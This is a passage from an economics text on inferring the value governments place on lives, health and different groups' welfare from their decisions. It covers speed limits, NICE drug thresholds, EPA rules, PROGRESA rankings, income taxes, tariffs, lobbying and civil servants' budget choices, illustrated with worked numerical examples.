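Estimating how many deaths the extra speed caused was also difficult. Drivers slow down when roads are dangerous, so a simple comparison finds almost no relationship between speeds and deaths. Ashenfelter and Greenstone therefore used only the changes in speed that came from the new limit. When they repeated the analysis for each state, the value of the time saved per death ranged from −$1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin. Chance alone could explain this spread, so it doesn't show that Wisconsin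 cared more about its drivers. The weighted average was $1.14 million, but the three statistically significant estimates averaged $2.31 million. If 21 researchers had each studied one state and journals had accepted only significant results, readers would have seen a figure twice as high as the full evidence supported.

To estimate the value itself, Ashenfelter and Greenstone modelled each state's choice as a comparison between its savings per death and its value of a statistical life. States that kept the 55 mph limit could in principle supply lower bounds, but only seven eligible states kept it. In a working-paper version, *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (2002), they reported that the model's estimates were generally below $1.54 million but very imprecise. They also call the estimates imprecise in the published version. If its assumptions about legislators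 are right, the study is good evidence of a ceiling on their values, but it doesn't show how far below the ceiling those values were.

Van Benthem studied the same change in western states and included consequences that Ashenfelter and Greenstone had left out. The table shows how the ceiling falls as the analyst counts more of the costs of driving faster.

| Costs counted | Highest value of a statistical life that would justify the 65 mph limit (2006 dollars) |
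|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | $5.08 million |
| Also non-fatal accidents | $3.70 million |
| Also fuel and climate damage | $2.78 million |
| Also fetal and infant health | $1.96 million |
| Also adult health | $0.87 million |

Which row to use depends on the purpose. If legislators in 1987 thought only about travel time and fatal crashes, the first row is the best guide to their values. Someone who wants to defend the decision today has to count every effect, and would need to value a statistical life at no more than $870,000. Van Benthem considers this far too low, since the values governments use are several times higher. The estimates of harm to adult health are uncertain, however. Reading the $870,000 as what legislators thought a life was worth would mistake their ignorance about pollution for a lack of concern about deaths.

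### Drug-funding committees

Committees that decide which drugs a health service should fund make hundreds of decisions, so an analyst can look for the price at which they switch from approving drugs to refusing them. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compares a new drug's extra cost with the extra QALYs it provides over existing treatment. For many years, NICE's stated range of acceptable cost was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

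Devlin and Parkin (2003), in *Does NICE have a cost effectiveness threshold*, examined NICE's decisions up to May 2002. They had enough data to model 33 of them, using the cost per year of life gained where no cost per QALY was available. Under a strict threshold, everything NICE approved would have cost less per QALY than everything it refused. But it refused a technique for examining cells at £1,100 and approved the obesity drug orlistat at £46,000. If these decisions were bounds on the value NICE placed on a QALY, that value would have to be both below £1,100 and above £46,000, so NICE must have considered something besides the central estimate of cost.

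Devlin and Parkin therefore used the logit model to estimate how the chance of refusal rises with cost, and defined the threshold as the cost at which approval and refusal are equally likely. The threshold was about £57,000 when cost was the only explanatory variable. It fell to between £35,000 and £40,000 when they also included the uncertainty of the evidence, the number of people with the disease and whether other treatments existed. These figures are rough because only seven of the 33 decisions were refusals.

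In *The Influence of Cost-effectiveness and Other Factors on NICE Decisions*, Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2013) extended the analysis to the end of 2011. Their statistical models included about 430 decisions. Each additional £1,000 per QALY reduced the odds of approval by about 7 per cent. The table compares their simplest model with the one that predicted decisions best.

| Chance that NICE approves | Cost per QALY, using cost alone | Cost per QALY, best-predicting model |
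|---|---|---|
| 75% | £27,548 | £27,047 |
| 50% | £43,949 | £39,417 |
| 25% | £60,377 | £51,754 |

Cost per QALY alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the decisions. This is only 15 percentage points better than guessing "approve" every time, which would have been right 67 per cent of the time because NICE approved about two thirds of these treatments. Still, cost per QALY predicted decisions far better than any other variable, and adding the others improved accuracy by only a few percentage points.

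Dakin and colleagues warn that their method could overstate the value NICE placed on a QALY, which they put at about £40,000. When a committee approves an expensive drug because the disease is severe or the patients are dying, and the model has no good measure of these reasons, the approval raises the estimated threshold instead. It is also hard to know which cost estimate the committee believed, since there were at least two candidates in 45 per cent of the decisions with usable figures. Dakin and colleagues could predict 93 per cent of decisions by using the figures that best suited the outcome, but this was partly circular, because they had to know the decision before choosing the figure.

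The threshold also varied by disease. In the best-predicting model, NICE was equally likely to approve or refuse a treatment at £20,356 per QALY for respiratory disease, £46,082 for cancer and £55,512 for diseases of the muscles and joints. Dakin and colleagues say these differences may reflect which treatments came up for appraisal in each area. No NICE policy calls for valuing a year of health almost three times as highly for an arthritis patient as for an asthma patient, as the thresholds would imply if they were taken as NICE's values.

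Similarly, in 156 submissions from July 2005 to March 2007, Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee became increasingly reluctant to recommend drugs that cost more than A$45,000 per QALY, but it had no absolute cut-off.

### Budgets and bargains

Even a strict threshold may reflect the size of the budget rather than what policymakers think health is worth. Suppose a health service has £10 million and three possible programmes. Screening costs £4 million and gains 800 QALYs, at £5,000 each. Surgery costs £6 million and gains 500, at £12,000 each. A new drug costs £5 million and gains 200, at £25,000 each. The service funds screening and surgery and has nothing left for the drug. Its decisions are consistent with any threshold between £12,000 and £25,000, but its managers may think a QALY is worth £60,000. If the budget rose to £15 million, they would also fund the drug, and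 the implied threshold would rise without any change in their values.

Under a fixed budget, a refusal does not give an upper bound on how much the managers value health, but it may give one for whoever set the budget. A parliament that knew an extra £5 million would buy 200 QALYs, and chose to spend the money on roads, must have thought the roads were worth more.

NICE describes its threshold in terms of opportunity cost, the health that other patients lose when money goes to a new drug. But Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that the £20,000 to £30,000 range came from early deliberations at NICE, before there was any good evidence of what the health service was giving up. Existing estimates suggest that the health service can produce a QALY for about £13,000. If that is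 right, a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY takes about 2.3 QALYs from other patients for each one it gains. A committee that approved the drug knowing this would be valuing a QALY for the patients who receive it at least 2.3 times as highly as a QALY for the others. More likely, the committee doesn't know who the others are. Patients who might benefit from the drug can give evidence to the committee, but those whose operations will be delayed can't know that they are affected.

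Bargaining can push a threshold in the other direction. Drug companies can learn from a published threshold how much they can charge, so a health service may set it below what it would be willing to pay. Suppose the service values a QALY at £40,000 and is considering ten drugs that would each gain one QALY. Eight of the makers would sell for £25,000, and the other two would accept no less than £35,000. If every maker that sells charges the full threshold, then at £35,000 the service gets all ten drugs and gains £5,000 on each, or £50,000 in total. At £25,000 it loses two drugs but gains £15,000 on each of the other eight, or £120,000 in total. The service should choose £25,000, and an analyst who took that as its value of a QALY would underestimate the value by £15,000.

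NICE's threshold rose to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY in April 2026. The change shows that a threshold may have little to do with how much anyone values health. The government announced the increase in December 2025 alongside a trade deal that, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025), would let British medicines enter the United States without tariffs. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues say the increase followed intense American pressure and warnings from drug companies that they might move investment elsewhere. NICE (2025) said the increase was meant to support the life sciences sector and the broader economy. It expected the higher range to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year, on top of the roughly 70 it already recommended.

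Ministers accepted the £5,000 rise in the threshold that April as part of a package, so the rise alone does not show that they had come to value a QALY more. They might value a QALY at £25,000, approve a drug that costs £33,000 per QALY, and regard the other £8,000 as payment for tariff-free exports and investment. We can infer from their decision only that they preferred the whole package to what they expected would happen if they refused it. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues argue that the promised economic benefits are largely unsubstantiated. If so, the deal may have been a bad one, but ministers who believed in those benefits could have accepted it without valuing health more than before.

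The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), which gave ministers the power to set the threshold, describes the figure as a matter of public policy that reflects how much of the health budget should go to innovative treatments. The government does not claim to have discovered a new value. Many who responded to its consultation objected to political interference. Because ministers now set the threshold, it is evidence of what they want, whereas before it was natural to read it as evidence of NICE's judgement.

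An unchanged threshold can be as misleading as a changed one. NICE's standard range had stayed the same in cash terms since its early years while prices rose. Read literally, this means that officials cared less about health every year. And because NICE does not routinely reconsider refusals, a drug it turned down at £33,000 per QALY under the old range may remain unavailable while a similar one is approved under the new range. Comparing the two decisions could help show when the rule changed, but not how NICE values the two groups of patients.

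### Rules that state no value

Some governments prefer not to put a price on health. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on emissions from combustion turbines and announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, though it still estimated what the rule would cost companies. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, note that the agency had valued such benefits for decades under presidents of both parties.

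An analyst can still infer a bound on the value the EPA places on preventing a death when the agency leaves that value out. The EPA continues to report the quantity of emissions, and other scientists can estimate how many deaths they cause. If the agency chose the weaker of two standards to save companies $10 million, and the additional pollution was expected to kill five people, it would be treating each death prevented as worth no more than $2 million. The bound would be the same if the agency had published a higher value or none.

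The EPA's figures for its 2024 standard on fine particles allow a more realistic calculation. It forecast that in 2032 the standard would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and yield up to $46 billion in net health benefits, with as much as $77 in benefits for every $1 spent. If all three figures describe the same scenario, the cost C satisfies

77C − C = $46 billion,

so C is about $605 million, or $135,000 per death prevented. A government that adopted the standard after weighing its costs and benefits would not have to value a life very highly. One that rejected it as too expensive, while accepting the forecast, would imply that preventing a death was worth less than $135,000. Even that is generous, because the same money would also prevent illness and 290,000 lost days of work.

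These bounds apply only to an agency that is free to weigh costs against benefits. Hubbell and Krupnick point out that in many cases the law does not let the EPA base its decision on such estimates. If Congress requires a standard regardless of cost, the cost per death prevented is not evidence of what EPA officials think a life is worth.

The EPA attributed the change to uncertainty, saying that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) agrees that the agency used to exaggerate these benefits, but argues that leaving them out altogether cannot be the remedy. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the EPA had long published ranges and probability distributions, and that it still gives dollar figures for costs, which are uncertain too.

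Uncertainty could justify rejecting a standard like the one from 2024, but only if officials expected it to prevent very few deaths. Van Benthem reports that the EPA had been using a value of a statistical life equivalent to about $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. At that value, $605 million is worth spending to prevent 82 deaths. An official who kept the old value and rejected the standard because of its cost would have to expect it to prevent fewer than 82 deaths, less than 2 per cent of the 4,500 the EPA forecast.

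## Recovering welfare weights from taxes, tariffs and eligibility rankings

A threshold implies roughly what a government will pay to add a year of health or prevent a death. To learn whose gains the government weights most heavily, an analyst has to know whom it serves first and how much each person stands to benefit.

Suppose a programme would be worth 3 to each member of group A and 1 to each member of group B, and the government can serve only one group. With welfare weights w_A and w_B, serving A is worth 3w_A and serving B is worth w_B. Putting A first therefore implies only that w_A is at least a third of w_B. A government would put A first if it weighted the groups equally, or even if it gave A half the weight of B. Putting B first would be much stronger evidence about the weights, because it would imply that w_B was at least three times w_A.

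A rule that ranks poor households ahead of rich ones is also ambiguous. The government may give the poor a higher weight, or it may weigh everyone equally and expect the poor to benefit more. If the poor benefit much more, the government could even give the rich a higher weight and still choose this rule.

### Whom PROGRESA favoured

In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tell these explanations apart by estimating how much each household gains from a programme. They apply the method to PROGRESA, which Mexico's government began in 1997. The programme paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if they kept up doctor's visits and school attendance. Within each village, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on characteristics such as income, language, occupation and housing. The government randomly picked 320 of the 506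 villages in the evaluation to start in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000.

Björkegren and colleagues first compare the two sets of villages to predict how the money would change each household's consumption, its young children's sick days and its older children's missed school days. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16 per cent and prevented one sick day a month for every six young children, but had almost no effect on missed school days. Consumption rose considerably more in indigenous households.

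They then look for the values that best explain the ranking, writing the value of serving a household as

w × (a + b₁c + b₂s + b₃m).

Here c, s and m are the predicted changes in consumption (in logarithms), sick days and missed school days, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the values that the policy implies for them. The number a is the value of providing the transfer regardless of its measured effects. The household's weight, w, depends on its income, its size, its head's age, whether the head is indigenous and whether the head finished middle school. To estimate the values and weights, Björkegren and colleagues use a version of the logit model that treats the top-ranked household as a choice from the whole list, the next as a choice from those that remain, and so on.

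The method works only if some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not its welfare weight, a condition economists call an exclusion restriction. Without it, the weights alone could explain any ranking, whatever the gains. Björkegren and colleagues assume that a household's weight did not depend on the finer details of its age and gender make-up, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, although these details help to predict its gains.

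Suppose such details mean that some households in group A gain 4 instead of 3, and some in group B gain 3 instead of 1. If a B household that gains 3 ranks level with an A household that gains 4, then 4w_A = 3w_B, so A's weight is exactly three quarters of B's. Before, we knew only that the ratio had a lower bound of one third. But if officials had a special concern for young women, the tie might reflect that concern instead.

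The table gives the results in log points, which are hundredths of a natural logarithm. Small values are close to percentages, but 61 log points is a factor of about 1.8.

| Characteristic | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 | Implied weight, 2003 | Weight stated by residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | +60.6 | −17.4 | +6.2 | +6.5 |
| Twice the income | −16.4 | −13.2 | −5.0 | −4.9 |
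| One more member | +11.6 | +10.4 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Head finished middle school | −100.7 | −72.7 | −41.6 | −6.5 |

Indigenous households ranked about 61 log points higher than similar households, but their greater gains more than explain this priority, so their implied welfare weight was no higher and, if anything, about 16 per cent lower. If all households had been weighted equally and outcomes had been valued in the same way, their advantage in the ranking would have been about 199 log points.

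The negative weight on indigenous households is less certain than the lack of favouritism towards them. The weight becomes positive when Björkegren and colleagues measure consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or when they use only eligibility instead of the full ranking. It is still much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking would suggest. Models that leave out consumption give weights close to the ranking, so the conclusion depends on counting extra consumption as a benefit.

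In 2023, Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 429 Mexican residents about which households should have priority. Their answers leaned the same way as the programme on income, household size and schooling, although the estimates for income and household size are too imprecise to rule out no preference. The sizes of the weights are harder to compare because the model fixes in advance how much random error the rankings contain. Residents gave indigenous households slightly more weight than others. The researchers' VoxDev summary, *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), presents this as a mismatch with the programme that a government could correct. But the survey came 24 years after the programme's ranking, and the revised score that Mexico adopted in 2003 already implied a positive weight on indigenous households.

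Björkegren and colleagues also test whether the policy deferred to households' own choices. A family that spends its money as well as it can by its own standards gets the same benefit from the last peso whatever it buys. A government that accepts those standards should therefore value the extra money without regard to how the family uses it. Any further value it places on consumption, health or schooling is paternalism, meaning that it values the outcome differently from the family. Björkegren and colleagues strongly reject the hypothesis of no paternalism. Their estimates imply that the policy gave more weight to consumption than households did, but those for health and schooling are imprecise.

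VoxDev's summary suggests that the programme's designers may have worried that parents spent too little on their children. A simpler explanation is that officials cared about need, which the five characteristics in the weights capture only roughly. If the neediest families also raised their consumption most, officials' concern for need would appear in the estimates as a value placed on consumption. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and the way the score was built makes it likely. Officials classified households as poor or not poor by income per person, then looked for characteristics that predicted the classification.

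The score's designers also chose it before anyone had measured the programme's effects. If they did not know that indigenous households would gain more, they may well have meant to favour those households. The implied weights are those that would make the ranking sensible to someone who knew the effects, so they are more useful for revising the score than for judging its designers.

### Weights implied by income taxes

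With an income tax, the benefit is easier to measure because a $1 tax cut is worth $1 to whoever receives it. The cost to the government varies because people who get a tax cut may change how much they earn, which changes how much tax they pay.

Suppose a $1 tax cut for low earners costs the government $1.15 after they adjust their behavior, while a $1 cut for top earners costs only 65 cents because they respond by earning more. A dollar of public money pays for 87 cents of tax cuts for low earners or $1.54 for top earners. A government that counted everyone's gains equally would cut taxes at the top and raise them at the bottom. If it thinks its current tax schedule is the best available, it must count a gain to a low earner as 1.15/0.65 = 1.77 times as valuable as an equal gain to a top earner.

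Let χ(y) be the weight on people with income y, and g(y) the net cost to the government of giving them one more dollar. Each dollar of public money spent on them produces χ(y)/g(y) of social value. Under the best tax schedule this ratio is the same at every income, since otherwise the government could increase social value by moving money to where the ratio was higher. The weights are therefore proportional to the costs. Only the ratios between weights matter, so we can set χ(y) equal to g(y). Economists call these inverse-optimum weights because they find them by assuming a schedule is optimal and working backwards.

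Hendren (2014), in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, extends earlier work to calculate the cost as

g(y) = 1 − εₚ [T(y) − T(0)] / [y − T(y)] − ζ τ / [1 − T(y)/y] − ε α τ / (1 − τ).

T(y) is the tax on income y, negative for people who receive more than they pay, and τ is the tax on the last dollar earned. The 1 is the tax cut itself, and the other terms are changes in revenue:

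- People may start work to get the tax cut. The participation elasticity εₚ measures how many do.
- Those who are better off may choose to work less or more, as measured by ζ.
- People who earn slightly more or less than y may move towards it. The elasticity ε measures how strongly they respond, and α depends on how many people have incomes on either side.

When α is positive, more people raise their earnings than lower them, and the extra tax they pay reduces the cost of the tax cut. In the US, α rises from about −1 at the bottom of the income distribution, passes zero at around $43,000 and reaches about 1.5 at the top.

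For top earners, Hendren assumes an ε of 0.3 and no effect on whether they work. If the tax on their last dollar is 44 per cent, the cost is

g = 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 × 0.44/0.56 ≈ 0.65.

For workers who qualify for the earned income tax credit, a payment to low earners, he adds 9 cents for people who start work and claim it. Suppose such workers have an ε of 0.14 and an α of −0.8, and lose 35 cents of their last dollar to taxes and reduced credits. Then

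g = 1 + 0.09 + 0.14 × 0.8 × 0.35/0.65 ≈ 1.15.

Hendren's estimates, based on all US income tax returns for 2012, also run from about 1.15 at the bottom to 0.65 at the top. Hendren concludes that gains to the poor should count for roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as gains to the rich. This is a mild preference for the poor. If the value of another dollar were inversely proportional to income, it would be worth ten times as much to someone earning $40,000 as to someone earning $400,000.

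The government may not think money matters so much less to the rich, or it may overestimate how strongly they respond to taxes. *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* (Lockwood and Weinzierl, 2016) cites a calculation by Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez that illustrates this. The top US tax rate, counting all taxes, was 42.5 per cent. If ε is 0.25, Hendren's formula gives top earners a weight of 1 − 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.425/0.575 ≈ 0.72. If officials believed that ε was 0.9, the same rate would imply a weight of about zero. Lockwood and Weinzierl found that the government's own estimates of this elasticity were small and stable, so officials, at least, probably did not exaggerate it.

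A negative weight would be harder to explain by values. It would mean that the government could make some people better off by cutting their taxes and still raise more revenue. François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro found that the weights on high earners in France in 1995 were negative unless people's work responded little to taxes. Hendren's weights for the US are all positive, but this depends on the model. In simulations in *A general theory of inverse welfare functions* (Bergstrom and Dodds 2026), some weights turn negative once the model includes property taxes, or allows for people who cluster at incomes where the tax rate jumps. Allowing taxes to affect wages makes the weights vary much less with income.

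### Weights implied by tariffs

Tariffs can be evidence of which workers a government favours. Suppose the US puts a 14 per cent tariff on shirts, and each extra dollar of shirt imports would lower prices, moving 10 cents from apparel workers to everyone else. Because of the tariff, buyers value the last imported shirts at $1.14 for every $1 the country pays for them. Keeping out another dollar's worth would therefore waste 14 cents. It would also move 10 cents back to apparel workers, so everyone else would lose 24 cents. If 14 per cent is the best tariff by the government's standards, the government must value 10 cents for apparel workers as much as 24 cents for everyone else, which means giving apparel workers 2.4 times the weight of other people.

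Adão, Sturm Becko and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Trade Not Free?*, apply this reasoning to the whole US tariff schedule for 2017, before the increases of 2018. Their formula for the tariff on a good is

t = −Σ β(n) × [change in person n's real income, relative to the average, per extra dollar of imports] + other motives,

where β(n) is the weight on person n and the sum runs over everyone in the country. They use a model of the US economy to estimate the income changes for workers in 22 sectors and 51 regions (the states and Washington, DC). They then find the weights that best explain the tariffs on 71,689 combinations of product and exporting country. They control for one other motive, the chance to improve the prices at which the country trades, and assume that any remaining motives are unrelated to the income changes.

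Workers in apparel, vehicles and metals have an average welfare weight 138 per cent above the national average, so giving one of them $1 counts as much as giving $2.38 to an American chosen at random. Weights differ far less by region. A dollar for someone in the most favoured state counts as much as $1.20 for someone in the least favoured. Redistribution between workers explains about a third of the variation in tariffs, almost all of it between sectors.

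These weights depend on accurate estimates of the income changes. Adão and colleagues tested their model against changes in earnings during the trade war that began in 2018 and could not reject its predictions. But the estimate was imprecise, so the real effects could have been much smaller or larger than predicted. The weights changed little when the analysis allowed for subsidies, income taxes, trade agreements and barriers other than tariffs. Across twelve such variations, the correlation with the original weights was at least 0.81.

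The same researchers have also estimated how much governments value people abroad. A large country can use a tariff to push down the prices that foreign exporters receive, which transfers money from foreigners to its own residents. Suppose that keeping out another dollar of imports would transfer 20 cents in this way. A government that ignored foreigners would set the tariff at 20 per cent. If it gave foreigners 75 per cent of the weight of its own residents, it would value the transfer at only 5 cents and set the tariff at 5 per cent.

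*A World Trading System For Whom?* (Adão, Sturm Becko and colleagues, 2025) estimates an average weight on foreigners of 0.75, so countries value a transfer to foreigners 25 per cent less than one to their own residents. The baseline estimates cover 28 trading partners and 5,113 products in 2001. Countries that put more weight on foreigners tended to receive more weight from them, after allowing for membership of the World Trade Organization and regional trade agreements.

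This does not mean that governments are generous to foreigners. A selfish government that feared retaliation, or had promised to keep its tariffs low, would set the same tariffs as one that cared about its trading partners. Adão and colleagues therefore call the weights "as-if" altruism. The weights measure how far countries take the harm to others into account, whatever the reason, so they would be a poor guide to what those countries would do if the rules broke down.

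### Lobbyists and swing states

Economists have long tried to explain why trade policy favours some workers. In a 1994 model by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, organised industries offer political contributions that depend on the tariffs the government chooses. The government maximises the sum of contributions and a times the general welfare. If L is the share of the population that works in organised industries, the weights are

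(a + 1)/(a + L) for people in organised industries, and a/(a + L) for everyone else.

Suppose a is 1 and a fifth of the population works in organised industries. Those workers have a weight of 2/1.2 = 1.67 and everyone else has a weight of 0.83, so the government acts as if a gain to an organised worker mattered twice as much. It does this to get the contributions, not out of special concern for these workers, and could turn against them if their industry stopped paying.

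The model also lets an analyst infer how much the government values contributions relative to general welfare. The ratio of organised workers' weight to that of others is 1 + 1/a. If this ratio were 2.4, a would be about 0.71, and the government would accept a loss of $1.40 in general welfare for each dollar of contributions.

Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi tested Grossman and Helpman's model in 1999. They counted an industry as organised if its campaign contributions exceeded a threshold, which they placed at a natural break in the data. Their approach relies on the model's account of politics from the start. Adão and colleagues instead estimate the weights without specifying a political process, assuming only that no change in tariffs could make some Americans better off without hurting others. They can then use those weights to test rival accounts of politics.

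They classify five sectors as organised, based on their spending per worker on trade lobbying: apparel, chemicals, electronics, oil and coal products, and primary metals. Whether a sector is organised explains about a fifth of the variation in weights across sectors and regions. This suggests that lobbying matters, but far less than in the model, where nothing else affects the weights. Vehicle workers have one of the highest weights but are not in the organised group.

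Adão and colleagues also tested a model by Xiangjun Ma and John McLaren in which parties care only about voters in presidential swing states. People in those states did not have significantly higher weights than other Americans. The model also implies that everyone else's weight is zero, which fits poorly with the finding that every group's estimated weight was clearly positive.

### What senior officials choose

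These weights all come from policies that many people helped to shape, but another approach is to study officials individually. Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants*, ran an experiment with 929 senior Pakistani officials taking a course required for promotion. Each official picked two priorities from a list of nine that included education, health, and law and order, then divided a hypothetical budget between them ten times. They were told to choose the best allocation for the country, regardless of what their own department might want.

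The relative cost of the two priorities changed from round to round, supposedly because some departments were more efficient than others. Suppose an official has 60 to spend, and a unit of health care costs 2 while a unit of education costs 1. An official who sees the two as perfect substitutes buys 60 units of education and no health care. One who thinks that each is useless without the other buys 20 units of each, and so spends 40 on health care because it is more expensive. Naseer and colleagues describe the range between these extremes with the formula

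u(x, y) = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)y^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here x and y are the amounts of the two priorities, and α is the weight on the first. The parameter ρ is 1 when the official treats the priorities as perfect substitutes, and it falls toward minus infinity as the official insists more on keeping the amounts in proportion.

About 81 per cent of the officials had a negative ρ, so they spent a larger share of the budget on a priority when it became more expensive. Most gave fairly similar weights to their two priorities, and only a tenth gave either a weight above 0.72. But ρ varied widely, so officials with the same two priorities might still want very different budgets. None of the personal characteristics that Naseer and colleagues examined, such as age, sex and education, predicted ρ.

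Most officials' choices satisfied the generalized axiom of revealed preference or came very close, but with ten choices each, this is a weak test. A stricter test, which measured consistency with the formula, gives more support to the idea that the officials had stable values. They scored 0.90 on average, compared with 0.80 for simulated officials whose choices satisfied the axiom but were otherwise random.

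No money was at stake, and Naseer and colleagues could not compare the answers with the officials' real decisions. The experiment also provides no evidence about how each official would trade off the seven priorities they did not pick. Education was by far the most popular choice, picked by 63 per cent of officials, yet Pakistan spent less than 2 per cent of its national income on it in 2023. Officials may have valued education less than its popularity suggests, since those who picked it gave it slightly less than half of what they allocated. Officials also negotiate policy with politicians and each other, and the result may not match what any of them would have chosen alone.

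### Whether anyone holds the implied weights

If policy is a compromise, the weights that would justify it may not reflect anyone's values. Examples include the rise in NICE's threshold as part of a trade deal and the extra weight on organised workers in Grossman and Helpman's model. Using such weights to judge policy is also a problem, because they justify whatever the government already does. If an analyst chooses weights that make the current tax schedule the best one, no small change to it can look like an improvement.

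Lockwood and Weinzierl inferred welfare weights from US taxes between 1979 and 2010. After a major reform in 1986, taxes on high earners were consistently much lower than economists' usual assumptions would recommend. They argue that at least one of three common beliefs must be wrong: that tax policy broadly reflects the public's values, that the public's view of how strongly people respond to taxes is close to economists' estimates, or that the public places very little value on extra money for the highest earners.

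They found some evidence against the first. Most Americans consistently said that high earners should pay more, and only a minority thought officials or policies took much account of the average citizen. But a new survey by Lockwood and Weinzierl suggested that such answers may depend on the information people receive, so they did not reach a firm conclusion.

The weights also changed with the law. Using weights inferred from taxes after the 1986 reform, Lockwood and Weinzierl estimated that unequal growth between 1980 and 2010 had a social cost equal to 4.3 per cent of total growth. With weights from before the reform, the cost was three times as high. The public's values may have changed that much around 1986, or one or both tax schedules may never have reflected them.

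Hendren replies that inverse-optimum weights are useful even if nobody holds them, because they measure what it costs to move money between rich and poor. Suppose a project would benefit low earners by $1 million and cost top earners $2 million. The government could instead give low earners the $1 million through the tax system, at a cost of $1.15 million. Taking $2 million from top earners would raise $1.3 million, since each dollar taken from them brings in only 65 cents. The government would have $150,000 left, so everyone could be better off than under the project. Anyone who wants people to be better off should therefore reject the project, however much they care about equality.

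If the project cost top earners only $1.5 million, taxing them by that amount would raise $975,000, which is not enough to pay for the low earners' $1 million. The project would then help low earners at a lower cost to top earners than taxes could. In principle, the government could adopt it and use taxes to compensate top earners, leaving everyone better off. Without that compensation, top earners would lose, and Hendren's weights cannot be used to decide the ethical question of whether the gain to low earners justifies that loss.

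This defence is convincing for small changes, which is all Hendren claims. A large transfer could change the cost of moving more money, and the calculation assumes that taxes do not affect wages. It also requires good estimates of how people respond to taxes, but officials need not have known them.

We can treat the tariff weights as costs too. In the shirt example, everyone else loses 24 cents for every 10 cents that reaches apparel workers, so the weight of 2.4 means that giving them a dollar this way costs everyone else $2.40. Hendren's figures imply that the government can give a low earner a dollar through the tax system for about $1.15. A tax cut cannot single out apparel workers, but if the government wants to help them because they are poor, it is a much cheaper way to do so.

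If the weights are read as costs, they can also justify changing a policy. Bergstrom and Dodds show that if society's actual weight on people at some income is higher than the implied one, a small tax cut for them is an improvement, even if the government pays for it by changing everyone's taxes or benefits by the same amount. In the US in 2012, the government could give low earners $1 by taking $1.77 from top earners. Someone who thought a dollar was worth three times as much to a low earner as to a top earner should therefore have wanted more redistribution than the tax system provided.

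## How income, credit and mistakes separate willingness to pay from benefit

A government might give more weight to a dollar for a low earner than to a dollar for a top earner because the dollar adds more to the low earner's wellbeing, or because the government cares more about that person's wellbeing. The weights inferred from taxes and tariffs combine these two reasons, since they apply to gains in money. We have to separate the reasons to work out how much something is worth to society from what people would pay for it.

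### From payments to social value

The following formula does the accounting:

Social value = Σ wᵢ × mᵢ × (Pᵢ + cᵢ) + E

Pᵢ is person i's willingness to pay, and cᵢ corrects it for mistakes, so Pᵢ + cᵢ is what she would pay if she understood what she was getting. Her marginal utility of income, mᵢ, is how much one more dollar adds to her wellbeing. Her welfare weight, wᵢ, now applies to wellbeing instead of money. The sum includes everyone, with costs entered as negative payments. E covers effects that nobody's payment reflects, such as harm to strangers.

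Suppose a village pump would add 0.004 units of wellbeing each to a labourer with $500 a year and a doctor with $5,000. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar adds 1/y to the wellbeing of someone with income y. Giving up $2 lowers the labourer's wellbeing by 2/500 = 0.004, and giving up $20 lowers the doctor's by 20/5,000 = 0.004. The labourer will therefore pay up to $2 for the pump, and the doctor up to $20.

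Their payments add up to $22. But if we weight their wellbeing equally, the labourer's $2 counts as much as the doctor's $20, and the pump is worth $40 in the doctor's dollars. If the labourer would pay $3 after learning that the pump's water is cleaner, then c is $1 and the total rises to $50.

Adding up payments without weights implicitly treats w × m as the same for everyone. Because a dollar adds ten times as much to the labourer's wellbeing as to the doctor's, the sum gives her wellbeing a tenth of the weight.

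Economists often write the marginal utility of income as y^(−ε), where ε = 1 gives the logarithmic case. If ε is 2, the labourer would pay only 20 cents for a gain that the doctor would buy for $20. For a single person, ε equals the γ that economists estimate from attitudes to risk. Those estimates ran from 0.24 for the volunteer's laboratory gambles to over 200 for household insurance, so they are a poor guide to ε. Applying one curve to everybody also requires comparing wellbeing between people, which we cannot do from their choices.

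### How far Kenyan families walk for clean water

In *Spring Cleaning*, Kremer, Leino and colleagues (2011) measured how protecting springs affected health in western Kenya and what families would give up for it. To protect a spring, workers encase it in concrete so that the water flows from a pipe and people no longer contaminate it by dipping in their vessels. A charity protected the springs in random order, which allowed the researchers to compare protected springs with those still waiting. The study covered 184 springs and 1,354 households.

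Protection reduced faecal contamination by 66 per cent at the spring but by only about 24 per cent in people's homes, probably because water picks up new germs when families carry and store it. Even so, the share of young children with diarrhoea in the past week fell by about a quarter, or 4.7 percentage points, from 19 per cent. The effect was mainly among girls, and Kremer and colleagues could not explain why.

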